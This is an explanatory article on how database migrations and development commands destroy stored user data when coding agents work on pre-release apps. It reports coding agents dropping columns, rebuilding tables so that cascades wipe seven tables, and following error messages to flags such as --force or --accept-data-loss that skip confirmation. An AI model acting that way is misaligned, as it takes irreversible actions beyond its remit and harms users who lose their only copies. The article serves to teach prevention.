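# Schema Migration and Data Loss When AI Coding Agents Work on Pre-Release Software with Real User Data

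## Databases, migrations and pre-release software with real users

Pre-release software is software its makers still call a prototype, an alpha, a beta or version 0.x. Often people already use it, and its database holds data they expect to still be there after the next update. Coding agents, which are language models that edit code and run commands by themselves to complete a programming task, work on many such projects. The agents can destroy the stored data, sometimes because they mistake it for leftover test material.

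A small recipe app, hypothetical but not unusual, is in beta with 10,000 user accounts in one database. One developer built it over a few months by instructing a coding agent. It is at version 0.4, and the developer still calls it a prototype. The users mostly signed up because a friend sent them a link. Since then they have typed in family recipes, corrected the quantities after cooking them and added notes to themselves, and most have no other copy.

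### Tables, schemas and migrations

The recipe app runs on PostgreSQL, a popular database program of the relational kind, which means that it keeps data in tables. A table, in the definition that PostgreSQL's *2.2. Concepts* gives, is a named collection of rows. Every row in a table has the same named columns, and each column takes one type of data, such as text or whole numbers. The app's `users` table has 10,000 rows, one for each account, and its `recipes` table has 85,000. The schema is the definition of the tables, their columns, the types and the relationships between tables. Developers write it in SQL, the standard language for relational databases, and this one is short:

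```sql
CREATE TABLE users (
  id            bigint PRIMARY KEY,
  email         text NOT NULL,
  display_name  text
);

CREATE TABLE recipes (
  id       bigint PRIMARY KEY,
  user_id  bigint REFERENCES users (id),
  title    text,
  body     text
);
```

The word `REFERENCES` makes `user_id` a foreign key. Under the rule in Cockroach Labs' *Foreign Key*, each value in such a column must either match a value in the other table or be empty, so a recipe cannot belong to account 10,432 if that account does not exist. This is called referential integrity, a term that PostgreSQL's *3.3. Foreign Keys* also uses. It also means that deleting an account that still has recipes fails with an error, unless the developer has added `ON DELETE CASCADE` to the foreign key, in which case the database deletes the account's recipes too.

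Suppose the developer wants each recipe to show how many people it feeds. New code that reads a `servings` column will fail against a database that has no such column, so the database has to change along with the code, and it has to keep its 85,000 recipes while it does. A migration is a scripted change that takes a database from one schema to another. (Some people use the word for a move to another vendor's database, which is a different job.) Here the migration is one line:

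```sql
ALTER TABLE recipes ADD COLUMN servings integer;
```

Developers keep migrations as dated or numbered files in the project, and a tool runs those that a database has not yet had, in order. Changing a database in small steps like this grew out of agile development, where the design changes as the program grows. In *Evolutionary Database Design*, Fowler and Sadalage describe techniques for doing this and report that these techniques work on systems both before and after release.

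Adding a column to a database table leaves the existing values alone. Dropping one takes an equally short command, but if the column holds 10,000 names, `ALTER TABLE users DROP COLUMN display_name;` deletes them all. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes a traditional migration as a file of SQL commands that runs in order, without protection or verification. Madden is writing for Prisma, a maker of migration tools whose newest version adds such checks, and some rival tools also have checks. The description is still basically right, because SQL itself does not mark dropping a column as riskier than adding one.

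### Restoring code and restoring rows

Nearly all software projects keep their code under version control, usually with a program called Git. Each time the developer saves a version of the project (a "commit"), Git stores the contents of every file in it. If an agent breaks the recipe app's search page on Tuesday, the developer can restore Monday's commit to get the page back exactly as it was.

The project's Git repository doesn't contain the database's rows. Users create those through the running app, which saves them directly to the database and not to project files. The repository does contain the migrations, which can mislead people. Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, describes migrations as Git commits for a database. The comparison works for order and history but not for contents, because a Git commit contains the files themselves, while a migration contains only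 instructions for changing the database's structure. Running all of the recipe app's migrations on an empty database produces a `users` table with the correct structure and no rows.

Reversing the migration does not help much either. After `display_name` has been dropped, a second migration can add a column with that name, but all 10,000 entries in it will be blank. In *The AI-Native SDLC Playbook Stops at the Database*, Mashraki writes that an agent can rewrite code in an afternoon but cannot regenerate the state that a company has accumulated over years. Mashraki builds a commercial tool for managing schemas and so has an interest in this point, though it hardly depends on who makes it. Because the information was stored only in the rows, recovering it requires another copy of the data, which in practice means a backup from before the change.

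The undo features of coding agents have the same limit. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, takes a snapshot of each file before editing it so that the user can rewind. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, these checkpoints cover only file changes, not actions on remote systems such as databases. They would usually also miss changes to a database stored as a single file in the project folder, as in some small apps. Anthropic notes that checkpoints track the edits Claude makes with its file-editing tools but not files modified by terminal commands, and an agent would normally run a migration with a terminal command.

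### Three environments and one connection string

Established teams run several copies of a system: development for building, staging for rehearsal and production for real users. Supabase's *Deployment & Branching* says an app usually has at least two of these environments. Supabase's *Managing Environments* describes a fuller arrangement of three databases, each tied to its own branch, or parallel line of work, in Git: a local database for the feature under construction, a staging database for the `develop` branch and a production database for the `main` branch. If a migration deletes something by mistake, the deletion can then show up in the local or staging database before the migration reaches real users' data.

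The program code is designed to be the same in every environment. The Twelve-Factor App, a set of rules for building web services, tells developers in *III. Config* to keep everything that varies between environments, including database addresses and passwords, out of the code. Its *IV. Backing services* says a developer should be able to swap a database on the local machine for one at a hosting company by changing only the address in the settings. That address is generally a connection string, which is a single line of text. Prisma's *Connection URIs* lists its parts as a user name, a password, a host (the machine), a port and the name of the database.

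```
DATABASE_URL=postgresql://app_owner:PASSWORD@HOST:5432/recipes
```

Developers commonly keep this line in a settings file named `.env` or `.env.local`, which they leave out of Git because it contains the password. This is good practice, but it means nobody can tell from the code whether a command will reach an empty practice database or the accounts of 10,000 people. That depends on the connection string, and the strings for the two databases may differ only in the host and password.

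Variable names and settings can also be a poor guide to which database a connection string points to. Replit, a service for building and publishing apps with an AI agent, gives every app a development database and a production database. Replit's *Development and production* explains that both use the name `DATABASE_URL`, with a different value in each environment. A developer may also see `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT=production` while connected to the development database, because that setting describes Replit's own platform and is unrelated to the app's data.

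The recipe app has none of this, only a single database. The developer created it in the first week to try things out, put its connection string in `.env`, and later published the app with the same string because it worked. In a guide for "vibe coders", people who build software mainly by instructing an AI, Supabase warns against using one project as both playground and live app. For a weekend project that has unexpectedly gained users, the guide recommends creating a new database for development and renaming the existing one so that its name ends in `prod`. The existing database is the one the developer had been experimenting in, and until someone renames it, nothing marks when its contents began to matter.

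Other projects have one database because the service they run on provides only one. Lovable, which builds apps from written descriptions, offered separate Test and Live databases as a beta feature and set 23 October 2026 as the date for retiring them. It told customers that from then on every project on its built-in backend would run on a single database, and the data they saw while building would be the published app's data. Lovable calls its preview, where developers try out unpublished work, a "staging environment", but says that it shares data with the published app. Base44, a similar service, has separate test data, but its preview reads and writes production data whenever testing mode is off.

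Replit's design is stricter because its agent cannot modify the production database directly. The agent can still change the structure of the development database, and those changes go to production when the developer publishes. Separate databases therefore protect users' rows from a stray command, but a bad migration can still reach production if it gets past Replit's warnings and the developer approves it.

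### What a coding agent can do in such a project

Anthropic defines agentic coding as work in which the AI reads files, runs commands and makes changes autonomously while the person watches, redirects it or walks away. A chat assistant, by contrast, returns text that a person has to apply. A coding agent repeatedly gathers context, acts and checks the result, and one request can set off dozens of actions.

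If the recipe app's developer asks for separate first and last names in place of `display_name`, the agent searches the project for every use of that column, reads the schema, edits the code, and writes and runs a migration. It then runs the tests, reads any error and tries again. Nobody has to give it the database password, because the migration tool reads the connection string from the settings file. The agent could also open `.env`, take the string and connect directly. Anthropic says Claude Code can run any terminal command the user could, though the permission settings determine what it may do without asking.

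On a project with one database, the user's access covers all the data. Madden concedes that giving an agent the production credentials is bad practice and that many developers do it anyway, "especially on small projects, because it's convenient." The recipe app's developer barely had a decision to make, because the production credentials are the only ones.

Code review is a weak defence here. A second person or AI can read a code change before it is merged into the main branch, but a command sent over a connection string takes effect at once and, as Mashraki observes, reaches production without a merge. The agent may also know very little about the database it is connected to. Each Claude Code session starts without the previous conversation, though it can draw on any notes and standing instructions the project keeps. The agent could count the rows in `users` with a one-line query, but it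 could not tell from a count of 10,000 whether the accounts belong to people or came from a script that generates sample accounts.

### Release status and the value of the data

The data in a program can matter whether or not the program has been released. The makers decide when to call it released, but whether the data matters depends on whether people expect to find it again and whether anyone could rebuild it from what remains after a loss.

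An agent or a person could easily mistake a version number below 1.0 for permission to wipe the database. Many projects number their versions according to *Semantic Versioning 2.0.0* (SemVer), which says that version zero is for initial development and that "Anything MAY change at any time." This rule applies to the public API, the set of functions that other programs call, which it says should not be considered stable. It doesn't cover stored data. SemVer also advises that software already used in production should probably be at 1.0.0, so by that standard the recipe app's 0.4 is out of date.

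The word "beta" does warn people of bugs, and traditionally of possible data loss too. If the developer had told everyone at sign-up that all accounts would be deleted on 1 March, few would have trusted the app with their only copy of a recipe, and wiping the data on that date would be fair. The developer gave no such notice. The label also does not reliably mean that a product is new or little used. Gmail was officially in beta until July 2009, long after people had come to rely on it for their mail.

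| | The data is disposable | The data matters |
|---|---|---|
| **Unreleased** | A prototype on the developer's laptop, with sample recipes that a script can generate again | The recipe app: version 0.4, in beta, with 10,000 user accounts |
| **Released** | The public demo of a finished accounting product, which returns to the same sample figures every night | An online shop with its customers' orders and payments |

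Everything that follows is about unreleased software whose data matters. The laptop prototype can have the same code, schema and version number as the recipe app, but it calls for the opposite treatment. Wiping its database is often the quickest way to change the schema, and code that keeps old sample recipes readable is wasted work. An agent that handled every prototype as carefully as the recipe app would also be making a mistake, though a less serious one.

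## How a schema change destroys stored data

Most changes to the recipe app's schema would be harmless, like adding the `servings` column. The harmful changes delete a column or table, convert values to a type that cannot hold them, fill gaps with invented values, or copy rows from one table to another and miss some. The SQL for any of these is short and looks ordinary to anyone who does not know what the tables contain.

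### Changes that remove or falsify values

The plainest case is dropping a column, or a whole table:

```sql
ALTER TABLE recipes DROP COLUMN private_notes;
DROP TABLE shopping_lists;
```

Suppose the developer took private notes off the recipe page last month to reduce clutter, but meant to bring them back. No file in the project now mentions `private_notes`, so an agent that searches the code for the name will find nothing and may remove the column as a leftover. The search shows whether the app still uses the column, but not whether it contains notes that users wrote.

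Narrowing a column's type is less obviously destructive. This command limits recipe titles to 40 characters:

```sql
ALTER TABLE recipes ALTER COLUMN title TYPE varchar(40);
```

If any title is longer, PostgreSQL stops with an error and leaves the table as it was. The loss comes with a small addition that makes the error go away:

```sql
ALTER TABLE recipes ALTER COLUMN title TYPE varchar(40)
  USING left(title, 40);
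```

Cut to 40 characters, the title "Grandma Ilse's plum cake, the version without almonds" becomes "Grandma Ilse's plum cake, the version wi". Numbers can change without an error. If a column stores preparation times in hours as decimals, changing its type to `integer` turns 1.5 into 2 and 0.25 into 0.

A new required column has the opposite problem, because it needs values that nobody has supplied. `NOT NULL` means that a column may not be empty, and PostgreSQL rejects such a column on a table that already has rows unless the command provides something to put in them. A default value satisfies the rule:

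```sql
ALTER TABLE recipes
  ADD COLUMN contains_nuts boolean NOT NULL DEFAULT false;
```

The database now records all 85,000 recipes as nut-free, although nobody has checked any of them. The command has deleted nothing, but once users start filling in the field, nobody can tell their answers from the default values. A column that allowed empty values would have kept "unknown" separate from "no". Filling the gaps in an existing column with a default does destroy information, for instance when a migration writes 4 into every empty `servings` field so that it can make the field required.

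Splitting or merging tables means copying rows, and the copying query determines which rows survive. *Baseline* (2025), a paper on versioning data, gives the example of splitting an `orders` table that repeats the customer's name and address in every order. The migration copies those columns into a new `customers` table without duplicates, gives each customer a key, adds a column for that key to `orders`, and drops the old name and address columns. If the query treats rows with the same name as duplicates, two people called Anna Schmidt become one customer, and one of their addresses is lost when the old columns are dropped. If it compares both name and address, an Anna Schmidt who moved house becomes two customers, but that is easy to repair.

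A merge can lose rows through a single word. Here an agent rebuilds `recipes` so that each row also holds its author's name:

```sql
CREATE TABLE recipes_new AS
  SELECT r.*, u.display_name AS author
  FROM recipes r JOIN users u ON u.id = r.user_id;
DROP TABLE recipes;
ALTER TABLE recipes_new RENAME TO recipes;
```

`JOIN` returns only the recipes that have a matching account. The app's schema allows `user_id` to be empty, so if the developer's 200 starter recipes have no owner, the new table omits them and has 84,800 rows, with no error message. `LEFT JOIN` would have kept them. Nguyen, Rezvani and Vujanic (2026), in *AptMQL-Bench*, measured a similar effect when they moved 21 databases from SQLite to MongoDB, which stores nested documents instead of tables. Their fixed conversion rule placed each row inside the row its foreign key pointed to and silently dropped rows that had no surviving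 parent, 25.9% of them in the worst case. A merge within one database can lose orphaned rows in the same way.

A new uniqueness rule is the last common case. Mashraki describes a team that wants to stop people from creating two accounts with one email address:

```sql
ALTER TABLE users
  ADD CONSTRAINT one_account_per_email UNIQUE (email);
```

In that example somebody has already cleaned up the old duplicates. If nobody has, the command fails, and the quickest way to make it succeed is to delete them first:

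```sql
DELETE FROM users a USING users b
WHERE a.email = b.email AND a.id > b.id;
```

This keeps the oldest account for each address. Someone who forgot about their first account and signed up again probably has all their recipes in the newer one. A safe migration would move those recipes to the surviving account before deleting anything. Without that step, a setting in the foreign key determines what happens to the recipes.

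### How deletions spread to other tables

A foreign key links a child table to the parent table it refers to. Here `recipes` is the child and `users` is the parent. The `ON DELETE` setting determines what happens to child rows when their parent row is deleted. `CASCADE` deletes them too. Cloudflare's *Define foreign keys* lists four other options. `SET NULL` sets the child rows' reference to null, and `SET DEFAULT` sets it to a default value. `RESTRICT` blocks the deletion immediately, while `NO ACTION`, the usual default, produces an error only if the references are still broken when the database checks them.

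These options apply to the deletion of rows. Commands that act on whole tables follow other rules, and the rules differ between database programs.

In PostgreSQL, a plain `DROP TABLE users` fails as long as `recipes` refers to it, because, as PostgreSQL's *Dependency Tracking* explains, nobody can drop an object that others still depend on. Adding `CASCADE` makes the command succeed. According to PostgreSQL's *DROP TABLE*, the option removes the other table's foreign-key constraint but leaves the table itself in place. The app would keep all 85,000 recipes, but their account numbers would refer to accounts that no longer exist, and only a copy of `users` could match those numbers to people again.

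`TRUNCATE` empties a table but keeps its structure. PostgreSQL's *TRUNCATE* defines the `CASCADE` option as also emptying every table with a foreign key to the named table, and then every table with a foreign key to one of those. If `comments` refers to `recipes` and `recipes` refers to `users`, then `TRUNCATE users CASCADE` empties all three, whatever the `ON DELETE` setting. Because it empties whole tables, the 200 starter recipes that belong to nobody are deleted too. The manual warns that "you might lose data you did not intend to".

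An agent could arrive at `TRUNCATE ... CASCADE` just by following PostgreSQL's error messages. Database.Guide's *How to Truncate Tables with Foreign Key Relationships in PostgreSQL* shows that without `CASCADE`, the command fails with a hint to truncate the referring table at the same time or to use `TRUNCATE ... CASCADE`. Following either suggestion empties the referring table too. With `CASCADE`, PostgreSQL prints a notice for each additional table it empties, but this helps only if someone reads it in time. The command can still be undone if it ran inside a transaction (a group of commands that take effect together) that hasn't been committed.

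SQLite, which keeps a whole database in one file and is common in small apps, has neither `TRUNCATE` nor `DROP TABLE ... CASCADE`, but a plain `DROP TABLE` can still delete rows from other tables. This can happen when foreign key enforcement is on. SQLite leaves it off by default, though many frameworks and hosting services turn it on. When enforcement is on, SQLite runs an implicit `DELETE FROM` on the table before removing it, which sets off the `ON DELETE` actions. In a demonstration in Database.Guide's *SQLite DROP TABLE*, dropping the parent table leaves the child table in place with its foreign key intact but no rows.

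The next table shows how each command affects the recipes when the foreign key from `recipes` to `users` has `ON DELETE CASCADE`.

| Command | PostgreSQL | SQLite with enforcement on |
|---|---|---|
| `DELETE FROM users` | Deletes every recipe that has an owner | Deletes every recipe that has an owner |
| `DROP TABLE users` | Fails; nothing changes | Deletes every recipe that has an owner |
| `DROP TABLE users CASCADE` | Recipes stay, without the foreign key | No such option |
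| `TRUNCATE users CASCADE` | Deletes all recipes | No such command |

SQLite's behaviour matters because developers who use it drop tables routinely. Its `ALTER TABLE` cannot make certain changes, such as altering a constraint, so the standard method is to build a new table, copy the rows, drop the old table and give the new one its name. If the recipe app ran on SQLite, making `display_name` a required column would look like this:

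```sql
PRAGMA foreign_keys = OFF;
CREATE TABLE users_new (
  id integer PRIMARY KEY, email text NOT NULL, display_name text NOT NULL);
INSERT INTO users_new SELECT id, email, display_name FROM users;
DROP TABLE users;
ALTER TABLE users_new RENAME TO users;
PRAGMA foreign_keys = ON;
```

The copy preserves the accounts, but the recipes are safe only because the first line turns enforcement off, and that line does not work everywhere.

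*DROP TABLE, CASCADE, Silence*, an entry in the public journal that a bot named SAM keeps about changes to its own code, describes one such loss. A coding agent managed by SAM needed to add two columns to the `projects` table. It chose to rebuild the table, with a line at the top of the migration to switch off foreign-key enforcement. That line failed, so dropping the old table also deleted every row in at least seven other tables that referred to it with `ON DELETE CASCADE`. The migration and the deployment both finished without an error. Five AI review agents had approved the change. One of their reviews had a section on migration safety, which covered column types, defaults and copying but not which other tables referred to `projects`. The data was recovered because the hosting service could restore the database to its state two minutes before the migration.

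The journal doesn't explain why the first line had no effect. The database ran on D1, Cloudflare's hosted version of SQLite. According to Cloudflare's manual, D1 runs every query inside a transaction, where that setting can't be changed. D1 offers `defer_foreign_keys` instead, which postpones the foreign-key check until the transaction ends. *How Cloudflare's D1 database makes valid SQLite migrations prone to data loss* (2026) points out that this doesn't postpone the cascade, which still deletes the child rows at once. The same post reports that Drizzle, a popular tool that generates migrations, writes the ineffective line into its migrations for D1. To prevent the deletion, the post recommends rebuilding each child table without the cascade, then the parent, then the children again with the cascade restored.

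SAM's agent didn't need to rebuild the table. Two `ADD COLUMN` commands could have made the same change, and later did. One of them gave every existing project the default `'github'`, which was presumably correct, since users had needed a GitHub repository to create a project until then. The agent's copying step also used `INSERT OR IGNORE`, a weakness the journal doesn't mention. This command makes SQLite skip any row that breaks a rule of the new table instead of stopping, so on other data the agent could have lost parent rows too.

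### Renaming a column for 10,000 users

The recipe app's `display_name` column had the name `full_name` in version 0.3, when the app already had its 10,000 accounts. Many users had entered nicknames, so the developer asked the agent to change the column's name to match. A rename ought to be the safest change there is. It becomes destructive when the migration consists of these two lines:

```sql
ALTER TABLE users DROP COLUMN full_name;
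ALTER TABLE users ADD COLUMN display_name text;
```

Afterwards the table has the right columns and 10,000 rows, and every `display_name` is empty.

A tool can generate those lines. Many projects keep the desired schema in a file, and a tool compares that file with the database and generates the SQL to make the database match. After the agent has edited the file, the tool finds `full_name` only in the database and `display_name` only in the file. Neither schema shows whether the developer renamed a column or abandoned one feature and started another. Unless the tool prompts the user or somebody specifies a rename, it generates SQL that drops the old column and adds the new one. Some tools do prompt the user, and Prisma's newest version lists what a change would drop before going ahead. Agents may also write the same destructive migration without such a tool. *Agent-Safe Database Migrations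 with Expand-Contract and Rollback Checkpoints* (2026), an engineer's guide, calls this a predictable failure in which the model responds to a rename by generating a destructive migration, then updates the code and moves on. The guide bases this claim on experience and gives no counts.

SQL has a command for the purpose, and it keeps every value:

```sql
ALTER TABLE users RENAME COLUMN full_name TO display_name;
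```

Its drawback is timing. Any copy of the app that still runs the old code will fail as soon as `full_name` is gone, and the new code fails until `display_name` exists. For that reason the guide would reject a direct rename in production by default, and it recommends expanding and contracting instead. This means adding the new form next to the old one, moving the data and the code across, and removing the old form only at the end. For the recipe app it takes six steps. Before the first, the developer or the agent records how many accounts there are and how many have a name:

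```sql
SELECT count(*), count(full_name) FROM users;
```

Both numbers should be 10,000.

1. Add the new column. The running code does not use it and carries on as before. Repeating the count should give the same two numbers.

   ```sql
   ALTER TABLE users ADD COLUMN display_name text;
   ```

2. Release code that writes every new or edited name to both columns. When it reads a name, it takes `display_name`, or `full_name` where `display_name` is still empty. To check this, edit the name on a test account and look at both columns. Also make sure that no old copy of the app is still running, since it would update only `full_name` and the columns would stop matching.

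3. Copy the existing names across in batches, so that no single command holds up the whole table.

   ```sql
   UPDATE users SET display_name = full_name
   WHERE display_name IS NULL AND id BETWEEN 1 AND 1000;
   ```

   The condition `display_name IS NULL` protects names that users have edited since step 2. When the last batch has run, this query should return two zeros:

   ```sql
   SELECT
     count(*) FILTER (WHERE display_name IS NULL) AS missing,
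     count(*) FILTER (WHERE display_name IS DISTINCT FROM full_name) AS different
   FROM users;
   ```

4. Release code that reads only `display_name` but still writes both columns. If names look wrong on the site, the developer can return to the previous release and lose nothing, because `full_name` is still up to date.

5. Search for anything else that reads `full_name`, such as exports, reports and scheduled jobs, and then release code that no longer writes it. From this release on, the old column falls behind. Going back is still possible, but somebody would first have to copy the newer names into `full_name`.

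6. After at least one uneventful release, take a backup, confirm that no account has a `full_name` without a `display_name`, and remove the old column.

   ```sql
   ALTER TABLE users DROP COLUMN full_name;
   ```

Only restoring the backup can undo step 6. If the copy in step 3 was exact, step 6 loses nothing, because every name is also in the new column. If the copy altered the names, for example by keeping only the first word, step 6 removes "Maria del Carmen Ruiz" from the database and leaves only "Maria". The check in step 3 therefore has to allow for any changes the copy makes on purpose. The guide's code tidies names as it copies them, but its checking query compares the raw values, so it would report correctly tidied names as errors. A developer who got used to dismissing those reports might dismiss a real one.

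Six steps are a lot for one column, and the guide's rule is stricter than the recipe app needs. The guide groups renames with drops as fast methods fit only for local or development databases, even though a drop deletes the values and a true rename keeps them. With one server and a tolerant group of beta users, the developer could take the app offline for a minute, run `RENAME COLUMN` and start the new code. Expanding and contracting is worth the trouble when several programs use the column, or when the change transforms the values, as in splitting one name into two. On the laptop prototype with its sample recipes, even the two-line version would be fine.

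### Why a harmful migration passes on an empty database

All of the migrations above are valid SQL, and nearly all would pass a test on an empty copy of the recipe app's database. The database program checks that a command is well formed, that the tables and columns it names exist, and that the stored rows satisfy any new rule. An empty table has no rows that could break a rule and no values to lose.

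| Change | Empty database | The recipe app's database |
|---|---|---|
| Drop `full_name`, add `display_name` | Succeeds | Succeeds, and 10,000 names are gone |
| Limit titles to 40 characters | Succeeds | Fails if any title is longer |
| Add a required column without a default | Succeeds | Fails |
| Allow one account per email address | Succeeds | Fails if two accounts share an address |
| Rebuild `recipes` with a `JOIN` | Succeeds | Succeeds, and recipes without an owner are gone |

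A few rows of sample data do not help much in judging whether a schema change is safe. In Mashraki's example, the tests pass on a development database with 40 accounts, and reviewers find nothing wrong with a three-line change that follows the plan. The change's safety depends on what is in the live table, which the project's files do not record.

The failures in the right-hand column are useful because a migration that stops with an error leaves the data unchanged. The danger is that a coding agent will read the error and try again. Each of these errors has a quick fix that makes the command succeed but damages the data, such as truncating values with `left(title, 40)`, filling in an invented default, or removing duplicates with `DELETE`. The final migration then runs without errors on the live database as well.

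Tests can catch these losses if they start from rows that resemble the real ones. For the recipe app, those rows would include a few overlong titles, two accounts that share an address and some recipes with no owner. The tests also have to compare the stored values before and after the migration. TestSprite, which sells software-testing tools, recommends checking that the row counts match. That check would expose the `JOIN` but miss the botched rename, because the rename leaves the number of accounts unchanged.

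A migration can cause an outage without losing data. When it locks a busy table (for 90 seconds, in Mashraki's example), the app can stop responding, but every row survives.

### Studies of migrations that models write

No study published by early December 2026 appears to measure how often model-written migrations preserve the data in an existing database. The number of such migrations is also unknown, and Dalessandro notes in *AI coding agents are writing your database migrations* that nobody has published what share of agents' code contributions are migration files. Several benchmarks test related abilities, but not whether existing data survives a migration.

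Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Database Scenarios*, set out to cover the whole life of a database in five phases, from design to maintenance. In the design and implementation phases, models plan a schema and write the commands that create its tables. In the maintenance phase, they read error logs and choose diagnostic tools. The models never change the schema of a database that already holds rows. The eleven models are also old, with GPT-4o among the strongest, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents. *How well do LLMs comprehend and design relational database schemata?* (2026) likewise concerns understanding and designing schemas. *EvoSchema* (2026) changes schemas, for example by adding columns and renaming tables, but only to prepare the test. The model then has to write correct queries against the altered schema.

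*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting much closer to the recipe app's. Coding agents build 32 web applications and extend each one through ten successive requests, 320 in all. After each extension, a browser-operating agent tries out both new and earlier features. The best of 14 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 0.694 out of 1, and the models were consistently weakest at making new features work with older ones. However, the tests do not check whether user data survives the changes. To keep each test short, the researchers put any records it needs into the request itself, as seed data for the agent to load. An agent that wiped the database at every request and reloaded the seed data could still pass. A fairly small change would let the benchmark test for data loss directly. Testers could enter records through the app, make the next request, and check whether the same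 records are still there.

A database can accept a script that does the wrong thing. Two papers confirm this with counts from moving Oracle databases to PostgreSQL, which is a change of vendor and not a migration in the sense used here. In *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*, Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026) had models translate program code stored in a database, then compared the translations' behavior with that of the originals in Oracle. Between 10% and 22% of the translations that PostgreSQL accepted were wrong. In *A Hybrid Dependency-Aware Framework for Task Decomposition and Dynamic Agent Generation*, Grynets, Kaskun and colleagues (2026) report that a different pipeline regenerated 623 of 1,006 files, and only 380 of those ran. The percentages are specific to Oracle's language and should not serve as estimates for schema changes.

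Nguyen and colleagues describe how agents lose data while restructuring it. After finding that fixed rules dropped rows, they had coding agents design and carry out the move to MongoDB, with a person reviewing the results. The agents often left out a few of a table's columns because of mismatched types, unexpected values or oversight. Sometimes an agent judged a whole table obsolete and excluded it. They do not report how often this happened. The first round of checks could not find every omission because it was based on the agent's own design, so any column missing from the design was also missing from the checks. The researchers added a script that looked for the values from every column of the old database in the new one. With that script and the human review, all 21 databases were transferred completely. The reviewer spent about 27 minutes per database on design and checking.

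## Development commands that erase a live database

The recipe app could also lose all its data without anyone writing a harmful migration. Migration tools include commands that deliberately empty a database, because a developer who is still designing a schema would rather start again than migrate ten sample recipes after every change. These commands act on whatever database the connection string points to. The recipe app has only one database, so running such a command would erase its users' data.

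Suppose the app uses Prisma, whose tools appear in most of the cases below. The commands described here are from version 7 and earlier. Prisma 8, the default by July 2026, has no reset command or shadow database, but a project on an older version keeps the old commands until someone upgrades it.

### Reset, push and the shadow database

`prisma migrate reset` deletes all the data in a database. According to Prisma's *reset*, the command reads the connection string from the project's settings, drops the database, creates a new one with the same name and runs all the project's migrations on it. If the host does not let a program drop databases, the command clears out the contents instead. Either way, the tables are correct but have no rows. Prisma labels the command as for development only, and it asks for confirmation before it runs. It is useful on the laptop prototype because it clears away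 a failed experiment in seconds and tests whether the migrations can still build the database from nothing.

`prisma db push` usually does less damage. It makes the database match the project's schema file without reading or writing any migrations. Prisma's *Prototyping your schema* recommends it for quick local work where only the end result matters, and notes that the changes cannot be previewed. The command removes anything missing from the schema file, such as a column the agent has just deleted from the file or a table another program created. If Prisma detects that a change could lose data, the command stops with an error, and the developer can rerun it with `--accept-data-loss`. Prisma's *push* also lists `--force-reset`, which empties the whole database before the push.

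In Prisma's worked example of push, a developer creates one sample user with one post, then adds a required `description` field to posts. The push fails because the existing post has no description. The next instruction is to reset all data in the database. That is reasonable advice when the only data is a sample user and post, but following it in the recipe app would erase all the users' data.

Drizzle's equivalent, `drizzle-kit push`, works similarly, but its makers recommend it more widely. Drizzle reports that dozens of teams and solo developers use it as their main way of changing production databases, so an agent that runs it on a live database is not misusing it. The risk lies in its `--force` flag, which accepts every data-losing statement in advance. Without the flag, a person has a chance to notice unexpected data loss before accepting it. In *drizzle-kit push tells me it found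 data-loss statements*, a user asks why the command wants to delete existing tables after what seemed to be ordinary setup.

Prisma uses a separate, disposable database, called the shadow database, to prevent data loss. According to Prisma's *About the shadow database*, the tool empties the shadow database, runs every existing migration in it to determine the schema they produce, and compares that schema with the development database. Any difference is drift. If there is none, Prisma generates the new migration and warns about data that the migration would destroy.

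Prisma normally creates and deletes the shadow database automatically. Some hosting companies do not let programs create databases, so their customers have to set up a second one and enter its connection string, either in a setting named `shadowDatabaseUrl` or in the command. Prisma then wipes the database at that address at the start of each run and, as Madden concedes, does not ask first. The manual warns developers not to give the shadow database the same address as the main one, because that "might delete all the data in your database".

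Prisma's error messages may give little help to someone who has not set up a shadow database. In *Prisma migrate dev shadow database error*, hanifb complains that on hosted databases such as Supabase, `prisma migrate dev` fails with errors that do not point to the solution. A developer or agent who has only one connection string, and knows only that Prisma needs another, could easily supply the same one again.

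| Command | Safeguard before data is lost | How to skip it |
|---|---|---|
| `prisma migrate reset` | Asks for confirmation | `--force` |
| `prisma db push` | Stops if it expects data loss | `--accept-data-loss` |
| `drizzle-kit push` | Asks for confirmation of data-losing statements | `--force` |
| Laravel's `migrate` | Asks for confirmation in production | `--force` |
| Rails' `db:schema:load` | Refuses if the database has a production label | `DISABLE_DATABASE_ENVIRONMENT_CHECK=1` |
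| Prisma commands that use a shadow database | None | Not needed |

Rails and Laravel, two frameworks for building web applications, take the environment into account. Laravel asks for confirmation before it changes a production database, but it goes by the environment name in the app's settings file, which can be wrong. Rails stores the name in the database itself. Its code, which APIdock's *check_protected_environments!* reproduces, compares the stored name with the current one before a destructive command. BigBinary's *Rails 5 prevents destructive action on production db* demonstrates the benefit with a development setup that points at a production database by mistake. The developer runs `db:schema:load`, which rebuilds the tables from the schema file, and Rails refuses. (The error message includes the variable that turns the check off.)

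This would probably not have protected the recipe app. Its developer created the database while trying things out. If every migration since then has run from the same laptop, the stored name is still `development`. That matches the current environment, so the command goes ahead.

### From drift to an empty database

The trouble often starts with drift, which means the database no longer matches its migration history. Suppose the agent added the `private_notes` column some months ago with `db push`. That was a defensible choice, since Prisma suggests `db push` for prototyping on a hosted database that doesn't allow a shadow database. The column works, but no migration file creates it.

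Now the developer asks for a `servings` column. The agent adds it to the schema file and runs `prisma migrate dev`, which normally writes and applies a new migration. Prisma's *Understanding Migrations* restricts this command to development with a disposable database. Prisma replays the old migrations in the shadow database, finds that they produce no `private_notes`, and stops. Older versions then offered to reset the database, with a warning that all data would be lost. Madden describes that prompt as "One `y` away from disaster." Version 6.5 removed the offer, but error messages in versions before 8 could still suggest the reset command.

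Problems other than drift can also lead to a reset. A migration may fail because it adds a required column to a table that already has rows, or the agent may switch to a Git branch whose migrations folder lacks a migration already applied to the database. Prisma's *Troubleshooting* covers all these situations, and its usual remedy in development is a reset. Even its procedure for keeping manual changes leads to a reset prompt, because it preserves the changed structure but not the rows.

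A person at a keyboard can read the warning and type `n`. An agent often runs commands in a way that does not let it answer prompts, so the command fails. The agent judges whether a step worked by the command's exit code, a number that is zero on success. The error message then suggests a flag that would let the command succeed. Madden quotes two such messages, one recommending `--force` when nobody is there to answer a prompt and the other recommending `--accept-data-loss` to get past the warnings.

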